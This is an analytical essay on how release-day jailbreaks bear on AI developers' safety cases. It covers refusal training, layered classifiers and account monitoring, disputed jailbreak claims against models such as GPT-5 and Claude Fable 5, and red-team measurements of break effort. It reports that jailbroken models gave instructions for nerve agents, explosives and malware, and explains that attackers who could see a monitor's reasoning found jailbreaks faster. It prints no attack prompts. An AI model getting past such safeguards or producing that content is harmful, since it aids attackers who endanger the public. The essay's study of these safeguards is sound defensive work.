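# What Release-Day Jailbreaks Imply for Deployment Safety Cases

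## Refusal training, jailbreaks and safety cases

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer the public chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The most capable models can help criminals as well as engineers, for example by finding flaws in software, so developers add safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block, and people usually find one within hours or days of a new model's release. Developers also publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe to release. The fullest form these reasons can take is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whether a release-day jailbreak refutes that argument depends on what the argument relies on.

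### What refusal training does

A model that has only learned to predict text will answer a dangerous question about as readily as a harmless one. Refusal training then teaches the model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its parameters until a refusal becomes the more likely reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI trains the model to follow a written set of principles.

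These methods all shift probabilities rather than installing a rule of the form "if the request is dangerous, refuse", and the shift spreads from the training examples to requests that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this effect during training and found that training on harmful prompts raised the chance of refusal for other harmful prompts because the model processed them similarly. The chance of refusal also rose for prompts that merely looked harmful, and in the early and middle phases of training it reached about 10% for normal prompts. Presumably, training also does too little to raise the chance of refusal for harmful requests that look unlike anything in the training set. The think tank CNAS makes a more general point in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026): a model learns an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, and better data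 makes that boundary more accurate but not perfect.

There is also evidence that the training is fairly shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that it had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites later studies that traced refusal in particular models to a small share of their components. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this literature, cautions that these findings come from selected models and that a localised refusal mechanism does not make safety as a whole an added filter. The weaker conclusion needed here is that refusal training targets what the model does with its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum puts attempts to remove the knowledge itself in a separate category, with problems of their own.

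Refusal training produces a tendency to refuse, which developers measure as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of cyberattack requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but Astra still answered about one request in twelve. If every fresh attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once by the eighth attempt and a 90% chance by the twenty-sixth. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure and developers notice repeated tries, so these numbers only illustrate how little a high refusal rate guarantees against a persistent attacker. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), called it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

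### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore put other safeguards between the user and the model, and can change them after release. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can neither patch nor withdraw the copies. Around a hosted model there are typically four layers:

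- Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests.
- Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that watch the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block harmful exchanges.
- Account monitoring and bans let the developer search past traffic for signs of misuse and cut off the users responsible.
- Access limits restrict who can use the model or its most dangerous capabilities, for instance through identity checks or by keeping those capabilities for vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access.

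Anthropic names these same four for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical deployment that shows how they work together. One classifier reads each request, rejects it if it looks harmful and logs the incident. If the request passes, a second classifier checks the request and answer together before the user sees the answer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to come back under another name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and its classifiers on the ones it has found. A prompt that defeats refusal training has therefore defeated only one of several safeguards,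 and the logs may contain its author's earlier attempts.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same prompts as the first. If a classifier missed one harmful exchange in a hundred, and its misses were independent of the model's, fewer than one in a thousand of OpenAI's test requests would get past both. Engineers routinely multiply failure rates this way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car with a separate brake on each wheel, which can still stop when one cable snaps. But it also lists jailbreaks among the possible causes of AI safeguards failing together, because a single prompt might mislead both the model and the systems watching it. A developer therefore cannot simply multiply the miss rates and has to test the layers by attacking them together. Bans and identity checks seem less exposed to this problem, since they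 do not depend on the wording of any one prompt.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few behaviours.

A restaurant chain might train its chatbot to talk freely about food but not to reveal the house recipes. A wording that gets the tomato soup recipe out of it but fails for the breads and puddings is a narrow jailbreak, while one that works for any dish on the menu is universal.

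The difference matters most when doing harm takes several steps. An attacker who needs help with every step gains little from a jailbreak that works for only one, and Anthropic gives this as a reason to treat broader jailbreaks as more severe. Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so a jailbreak can get past them without producing anything dangerous. The company treats jailbreaks that only get answers to such requests as minor.

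Definitions of "universal" vary, so even a truthful statement that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows which definition they used. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as a mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as it would with no safeguards. Anthropic's wording requires only that the technique unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. A method that unblocked most of a domain, or that got somewhat degraded answers across all of it, would be universal under Anthropic's definition but not under the stricter one.

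### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They say a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a finding that, if true, removes the support for a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes defeaters more loosely, as doubts about the case.

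A passenger lift illustrates all four. The claim is that the lift is safe for eight people. The evidence is a test in which the cable held ten times their weight. The argument is that a cable this strong will not snap under a normal load, and that nothing else would let the lift fall. A defeater would be the discovery that the engineers had tested a different cable. The lift might still be safe, but nobody would yet have given a good reason to think so. That would still damage the safety case, because the burden of proof lies with the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Claims about AI systems can be very exact. The paper's sketch of a safety case, for example, treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least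 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. That practice had given developers little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole.

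AI developers have not reached the standard of those industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection than missing rigour, which is that AI safety cases tend to conclude that a model is safe because its developer looked for problems at the time of release and found none. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions taken throughout their development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The objection applies directly to jailbreaks, because the first outsider to find a problem undermines a safety case that rests on the developer having found none.

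### Four kinds of argument

What a jailbreak does to a safety case depends on the kind of argument inside it. Clymer and colleagues distinguished four in their 2024 report:

1. Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
2. Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures in place around it.
3. Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
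4. Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

A jailbreak barely weakens an inability argument, because evaluators who make one already assume that users can access all of the model's capabilities. They train the model to do dangerous tasks as well as it can before concluding that it can't do them. But this argument is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on its own scale for cyber capability, so the company could hardly argue inability there. Control arguments rely on measures such as classifiers and monitoring, and a jailbreak weakens them only if it gets past those measures too.

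Refusal training belongs under trustworthiness, and the 2024 report lists robustness to jailbreaks as an example of trustworthy behaviour. The report also explains why pre-release tests are weak evidence of this robustness. Users may collectively put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. A deployed model also receives many more inputs than a model under test, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use.

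### A toy safety case

Here is a safety case for an imaginary chatbot, resting on refusals alone.

1. Claim: releasing the chatbot does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above the level its developer accepts.
2. Premise: the chatbot can add to that risk only by answering a dangerous request.
3. Premise: the chatbot refuses every dangerous request, however the user words it. *(A release-day jailbreak removes this premise.)*
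4. Evidence for line 3: expert testers spent 500 hours making dangerous requests before release, and the chatbot refused them all.
5. Argument: if only an answer can add to the risk, and the chatbot never gives one, the claim in line 1 follows.

After a jailbreak, the reasoning in line 5 is still valid and line 4 is still true, because the testers did get only refusals. The jailbreak shows that line 3 is false, since line 3 covers every dangerous request and one answered request is a counterexample. A narrow jailbreak therefore defeats the case as fully as a universal one, provided that it unblocks something dangerous. This is a serious weakness in the toy case, which cannot distinguish a minor failure from a total one. More testing would not make line 3 true, even for a developer with more resources. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged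 that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, which suggests that for any current model line 3 is false before release day, even though no counterexample has been published yet.

Patching the jailbreak makes the chatbot refuse that prompt again, but it remains just as doubtful that the chatbot refuses every dangerous request. The developer could instead claim that it refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests, which a single jailbreak would not disprove. But that rate alone would not support the safety case's conclusion. The developer would also have to estimate how many people will seek dangerous answers, how long they will keep trying and how much the answers they get would help them.

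The AI Security Institute imagines a response team that sees a jailbreak on social media and turns to the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. From the toy case, the team would learn only that its colleagues had assumed this would not happen. If a developer cannot promise that its model will refuse every dangerous request, the safety case needs a premise that can stay true after the first jailbreak and, together with the other premises, still supports line 1. The 2025 example safety case tries to base this premise on how much effort a jailbreak requires and how quickly the developer responds.

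## What has been broken on release day

The toy safety case fails as soon as anyone gets one dangerous answer out of the chatbot, and for many well-known models someone has claimed to have done so almost immediately after release. The most prominent claimant is an anonymous jailbreaker who posts on X as Pliny the Liberator. In May 2024 he announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the day it launched. Security companies now make similar announcements, which are presumably good advertising for them.

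### The public record

The trade press has covered four later cases. Dataconomy (2025) reported Pliny's jailbreak of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* covered reported jailbreaks of GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss. CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* carries an announcement by AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* gives both Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's reply.

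| Model | Released | Time to claimed break | Claimed by | What they obtained | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Day one | Pliny | Instructions for methamphetamine, petrol bombs, VX nerve agent and malware | OpenAI had judged before release that the models stayed below its high-risk thresholds |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX | Instructions for explosive devices, including petrol bombs | OpenAI said it was continually improving its safeguards |
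| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 30 minutes | AIM Intelligence | Instructions for sarin and smallpox virus | None in AIM's announcement |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | "Shortly after" release | Pliny | Material on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems |

Some times in the table measure time to break, which runs from a model's release, and others measure break effort, which is the work an attacker puts in. Headlines mix the two. AIM said it had bypassed Opus 4.6 "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6", which could mean either. (Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* dates the release to 5 February, but Seoul is 17 hours ahead of San Francisco, so both dates may be right.) AIM had earlier broken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes, according to Business Today (2025). Those five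 minutes were break effort, and the story appeared more than two weeks after the model's release, so it is not evidence of a release-day break.

The gpt-oss jailbreak matters less than it seems to, because OpenAI's safety case is an inability argument, which already allows for jailbreaks. Using what it called "worst-case fine-tuning", OpenAI had deliberately trained the larger model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become. The company's safety advisers then concluded that the models stayed below its high-risk thresholds. Pliny's screenshots would weaken that argument only if they showed the model doing something more dangerous than OpenAI's own testers had got it to do.

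The jailbreak of GPT-5 looks more embarrassing, even though the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, gave little reason to expect GPT-5 to resist jailbreaks much better than its predecessors. On an academic jailbreak test in the card, it did only about as well as the older o3 and GPT-4o. The jailbreak looks embarrassing because an OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model before release. OpenAI had also trained it with a new method that aims for the most helpful safe answer instead of a flat refusal.

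### What a demonstration shows

A typical demonstration is a screenshot or short transcript with one or a few forbidden outputs. If genuine, it proves that the model gave an answer its training should have prevented, but it doesn't establish several other things an attacker would need to know.

A screenshot of a jailbreak doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Language models can write fluent instructions that do not work, and the people who post them can rarely check. Business Today called Gemini's instructions for making smallpox virus "viable", but only two laboratories in the world are allowed to hold that virus, so very few people could test them. An expert could still look for mistakes in the text, and the public would learn much more from that review than from the screenshot.

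A jailbreak's breadth is also hard to judge from a few examples. AIM described the weakness it found in Opus 4.6 as "near-universal" and said it worked across multiple sensitive topics, but in its announcement it named only sarin, smallpox and anthrax. A successful answer doesn't show how many attempts came before it, either. Dataconomy quotes Pliny as saying of gpt-oss, "Took some tweakin!", which could mean ten minutes of work or a whole day.

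A single answer is also weak evidence that the technique would work throughout a long task. Suppose a technique works on four questions out of five, and a project needs 20 answers. The attacker would need about 25 attempts on average and would be blocked about five times. On a hosted model, each block gives the developer a chance to notice the account. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads work on jailbreaks at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information through a process requiring many exchanges with the model, rather than a single toxic reply.

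Some public claims have more evidence behind them than screenshots. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 with no safety instructions in its system prompt, the text a company gives a model before the user's first message, and scored it at 13.6% for safety. With basic safety instructions, the score rose to 57.1%. Because the setup can change the result this much, a demonstration that doesn't describe its setup is hard to interpret. The lower score still matters if attackers can choose to use the model without those instructions.

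### Heavily and lightly protected topics

Davies's team took about 5 hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful topics.

Davies attributes the difference to dedicated investment. Developers concentrate their classifiers and extra training on a small set of especially dangerous requests. Greater capability alone does not seem to close the gap. In a jailbreaking competition that the institute ran with the security company Grey Swan, scores on a capability test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

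Extending the strongest protection to every topic would block more of users' innocent requests. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026, the new version flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also accepts some gaps in coverage. It lists scams, cheating in games and solving captchas (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers cover some of these.

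A model can therefore look robust in its system card and broken on social media on the same day. Suppose a developer releases the model Davies described, with a system card reporting that experts needed five hours to break its protections against biological misuse. Within ten minutes, someone with similar skills could have a screenshot of it explaining how to make a petrol bomb. The system card and the screenshot would both be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the model.

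The figures come from one expert team and one unnamed model, and Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric". Other models may have larger or smaller gaps, since he also found that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. But a thirtyfold difference would be large even with considerable measurement error.

A safety case must therefore name the topics it covers. A screenshot of a model explaining how to make a petrol bomb doesn't refute a claim that biological misuse is difficult. But the developer must then argue separately that the lightly protected topics cannot lead to harm on the scale the case addresses. This is easy for petrol bombs, which people have made without AI since the 1930s. It would be harder for fraud, where each incident is small but a model could help with a great many of them.

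By the same reasoning, AIM's claim about Opus 4.6 is potentially the most serious in the table, because smallpox and anthrax belong to the category that developers protect most. It is also among the least supported. AIM sells security services and announced the result itself, and the announcement includes no independent assessment of the outputs and no response from Anthropic. Getting a few answers in half an hour would also be consistent with a universal jailbreak of the same model taking several hours, since a few answers are much easier to get.

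### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted several screenshots, along with what he presented as the model's system prompt. The prompt adds little to his case because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them, so the claim rests on the screenshots.

An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like developing biological weapons or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only got the model to keep answering despite its own refusals, a well-known weakness of nearly all language models, and had not disabled the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and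 that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content.

Screenshots of a Fable 5 conversation can contain another model's work. When a classifier detects a request in a high-risk area, the system hands the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which may answer it. Anthropic did not tell SecurityWeek which model had written the disputed outputs, though Opus 4.8 is the obvious candidate. If Opus 4.8 did write them, those screenshots would show a classifier working as intended.

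The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. If refusals count as a safeguard, then getting a model past them is a jailbreak, even if the output is unremarkable. Anthropic used the word in roughly this way later the same month, when it described jailbreaks in general as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards and called those reported for Fable 5 so far "minor". That is a better description than denying there was a jailbreak, because a definition that requires serious harm would let a developer report no jailbreaks even after its safeguards had failed, as long as the output wasn't very dangerous. Anthropic's underlying point is still sound for a safety case that relies on classifiers.

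The rest of the disagreement is factual, and someone with the full conversations could probably settle it. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so in June it could have identified which model wrote the output in each screenshot and checked whether a classifier had intervened. An independent evaluator could then have compared the requests with the company's list of what its classifiers should block. On that list, for example, writing malware is prohibited and high-level descriptions of cyberattacks are benign. If the evaluator had found working malware written by Fable 5 itself, Anthropic would have been wrong about its core safeguards. If the evaluator had found only textbook explanations, Pliny would have shown little more than that the refusals were weak.

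Specialists would also have to judge how much the outputs added to what an attacker could already get. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that leads a model to it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. Anthropic's reply that Pliny's material was already public is therefore relevant, but it carries less weight for beginners than for experts, since a model can save a beginner the work of finding and understanding scattered information.

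Later evidence favours Anthropic a little. Its threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) covers malicious operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of them involved Fable or the similarly capable Mythos models. But Fable 5 came out only in June and was then offline for more than two weeks under a US government order. The report also covers only the misuse that Anthropic caught, so it would not include a jailbreak that evaded the company's monitoring.

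Pliny seems to have shown that people can get past Fable 5's refusals, but there is no good public evidence that he got anything dangerous that way. This conclusion relies partly on records that only Anthropic could inspect, so a safety case that depended on it would need someone outside Anthropic to check those records.

### Which attempts become public

Pliny's claim spread further than Anthropic's answer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, said that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" and did not mention the dispute. One commenter, Matthias Urlichs, thought the break meant "not much", because Pliny seemed to have needed all his tricks and experience that hardly anyone else has. That is a fair point about how hard the jailbreak was to find, but it would stop being reassuring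 if Pliny published a method that people without his experience could copy.

The record also has a more general bias, because people post their successes and seldom their failures. Suppose 1,000 people try to jailbreak a new model on its first day, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding. On average 995 of them fail, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. If the developer halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one success is still 92%, and even a tenfold reduction only lowers it to 39%. A developer could make real progress and see almost no change in the headlines, which report the fastest success and omit the number of people who tried.

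Developers also select their evidence, often to show that their safeguards held. When Anthropic defended Fable 5, it cited thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That evidence is useful, but the public will keep trying for much longer than the testers did.

The most serious jailbreaks may be missing from the public record. A criminal with a reliable technique has a strong reason to keep it secret, and a responsible researcher will usually report it privately. Davies says his team found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with the companies to fix them. Social media probably makes minor jailbreaks look more important than they are, and it gives little idea of how common serious ones are.

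OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no row in the table. The company released it in September 2026, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, described it as more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. People may have attacked it on the first day and failed, succeeded and kept quiet, or posted a success that no journalist followed up. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to record failed attempts too, including how long each person tried and what would have counted as success.

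## How time to break is measured

A few evaluators record how long they tried and what they counted as success. Their results range from a jailbreak in about ten minutes to no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. This range reflects differences in the tests as well as the models, so a reported time means little unless the reader knows when the clock started, who attacked, what access they had, which domain they attacked and what counted as success.

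### Calendar time and effort

Most published figures measure break effort, not time to break. Suppose finding a certain jailbreak takes six hours of expert work. An expert who starts when the model is released will find it by that evening, while an equally skilled hobbyist who spends an hour on it every Sunday will find it on the sixth Sunday. If nobody attacks the model, it has no time to break, though its safeguards are just as weak. Time to break therefore depends on how many people attack and how motivated they are, so an obscure chatbot could go unbroken for months. Break effort is closer to a property of the model itself, and a developer can measure it before release.

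Jailbreaking effort is measured in several units that can't be converted into one another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) searching for universal jailbreaks of its new models. Human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute often needed only hours to find some.

Prices are also hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated for the research nonprofit FAR.AI what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak of each of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gave a price of $24 for breaking the cyber protections of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, apparently the testers' spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. Timm and colleagues also estimated $206 for an attacker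 who works through candidates until one proves reliable, and $954 for an attacker who skips the quick first check and tests every candidate in full. The estimates cover only the fees for using the model and leave out the work of building a toolkit, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's.

### The measurements and their settings

The settings in the first row of the table below come from the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the times come from Davies's talk, which presented the same comparison. OpenAI published the institute's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in those models' system cards. CNAS gives the totals for Anthropic's classifier tests and repeats the institute's result for Claude Fable 5 from that model's system card. The bounty total comes from Anthropic.

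| Target | Who attacked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models released six months apart | An expert at the AI Security Institute | A universal jailbreak for biological misuse, with a high rate of compliance | About 10 minutes for the earlier model, over 7 hours for the later one |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Experts at the institute | Prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied | 6 hours |
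| GPT-5.6, before release | Experts at the institute, with privileged access | A universal jailbreak for cyber misuse | Found in every round, often within hours |
| Anthropic's classifiers, reported in January 2026 | Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) | A universal jailbreak | None in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Participants in Anthropic's bounty | A universal jailbreak | None in over 1,000 hours |
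| Claude Fable 5 | Experts at the institute | A jailbreak for single exchanges, then for long tasks | Hours for the first, days for the second |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, through the public interface | Harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one domain | About $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI, through the public interface | The same | None found, with an estimated cost above $14,200 |

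The pre-release tests measured time from when the testers got access. Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI released it on 9 July. If one of them had kept a jailbreak to itself and it had still worked at launch, the model's time to break could have been a few minutes, despite a break effort of several weeks.

After a developer blocks a reported jailbreak, time to break has to be measured again. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported. The times the institute measured therefore apply to versions the public never used, although it expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied kept the institute from checking the final safeguards, so it could not tell whether the released model would have taken longer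 than six hours to break.

The measured time may also leave out work done before the test began. Davies explains that his team broke the earlier of the two unnamed models in about ten minutes because they used a public attack they already knew. That figure excludes the effort of inventing the attack, so the fortyfold rise is partly the difference between reusing an attack and finding a new one. The rise is still real progress, since the later model evidently resisted the attacks the team could reuse, but it doesn't show how long the earlier model would have lasted against someone without a known attack.

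FAR.AI's test shows unusually clearly how much results depend on the attacker's experience. Its toolkit combined known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 to the specifications of one experienced red-teamer. Each candidate was first tried on eight harmful requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full set of 72. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random candidates (about 6%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the red-teamer's 500 (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

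Time to break also depends on the skill of the expert attackers, which can change. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take the same team much less time today, even with the same safeguards.

In the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute's experts had far better access than a criminal would have. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the model, see the exact wording of the policy it enforced and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. Someone who knows which layer blocked a request doesn't have to guess what to change, so this access presumably shortened the search for a jailbreak. To find out by how much, the same team would have to attack a comparable system through the public interface.

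Robustness varies by domain in FAR.AI's test too. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend about $102 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for chemistry. They found none for biology, even with the red-teamer's candidates, although the same approach had produced ten against Grok 4.3, the previous version. A headline price of $58 for Grok 4.5 is therefore accurate only for an attacker who doesn't mind which domain the jailbreak works in.

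The definition of success varies most. The institute needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend the jailbreak to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. For GPT-5.5, the six hours already included agentic tasks, so the two times in hours aren't directly comparable. Fable 5 seems to have lasted longer on the harder, agentic criterion, though its days may be calendar days, while the six hours for GPT-5.5 are hours of expert work. The agentic criterion is also more relevant to cyberattacks, because OpenAI expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model before it gives meaningful help.

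Even a strict criterion usually doesn't test whether the answers are correct. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. FAR.AI's judges checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

Those judges were AI models. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% that FAR.AI required, so FAR.AI probably rejected some universal jailbreaks.

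More recent system cards use still other criteria. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This criterion concerns how much harm a jailbreak could do, so readers cannot compare the result with the earlier statements about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI ranks GPT-6 Astra well above GPT-5.6 Sol for robustness, including over longer tasks, but gives no duration for either. If experts often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6, a significantly more robust model might take them a day or several months.

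### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, in the week of 13 July 2026, just after its release. None of the 1,500 candidate jailbreaks was universal in any domain, yet the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its own testing. Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but the institute jailbroke it within hours. This pattern suggests that the two organizations' tests differ systematically.

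The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI used only static attacks, which do not change in response to what the model does. The institute's experts could watch an attempt fail, work out why and try something else. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods for a later version of their test because these cost much more to run, but they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that automated attacks on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in under 0.2% of attempts when static and in up to 8.5% when they adapted to the model's replies.

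Access probably mattered as well, because FAR.AI had an ordinary customer's view of the system and could not see the monitor's reasoning. FAR.AI also tested a different version, since OpenAI had by then worked to block the particular jailbreaks that the institute had reported. FAR.AI scored written answers to separate requests, while the institute's jailbreaks also worked in long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. This last difference does not help explain the institute's success, but makes it more impressive.

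Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because they all changed at once. Having the institute's experts test the released version of the model through only the public interface would separate the effect of adaptation from that of access.

Until then, the two results are best read as describing two different attackers. FAR.AI's test approximates someone who collects techniques from public forums, combines them and gives up if none works. A safety case could cite it as evidence that such a person would fail against GPT-5.6 Sol, but not as evidence about a skilled and patient team. The institute's result is much more relevant to that team, even after allowing for the institute's privileged access. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit, calling its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

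### When nobody finds a jailbreak

If 1,000 hours of attacks produce no universal jailbreak, the break effort is more than 1,000 hours, but the test doesn't show how much more. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation, meaning that the observers stopped watching before the event happened. For example, if a light bulb is still burning when a laboratory switches it off after 1,000 hours, recording its lifetime as 1,000 hours would understate it, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the bulb would never burn out.

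A censored result still puts a limit on how easy the jailbreak can be to find. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour of work. The chance that they find none in T hours is then

e^(−λT).

The higher the rate, the less plausible a long run without a jailbreak becomes. To get a 95% upper bound, find the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

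e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

Any rate above the bound would have produced at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. For the Fable 5 bounty, with T = 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one jailbreak for every 333 hours of work. For the 1,700 hours of classifier tests, it is about 0.0018 per hour, or one for every 567 hours.

One attacker working 40 hours a week would need about eight weeks to put in 333 hours. But a prominent release attracts many attackers at once. If 500 people with the same skill as the bounty's participants worked in parallel, their combined rate at the upper bound would be 500 × 0.003 = 1.5 jailbreaks per hour. The expected wait for the first jailbreak would be 1/1.5 hours, or 40 minutes, and the chance of at least one within an hour would be 78%.

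So 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are statistically compatible with a break within hours of release. That doesn't mean such a break will happen, because the true rate may be far below the bound and could even be zero. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on choosing a pessimistic rate. At 0.0007 jailbreaks per hour, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours, and 500 attackers would still find their first in just under three hours on average.

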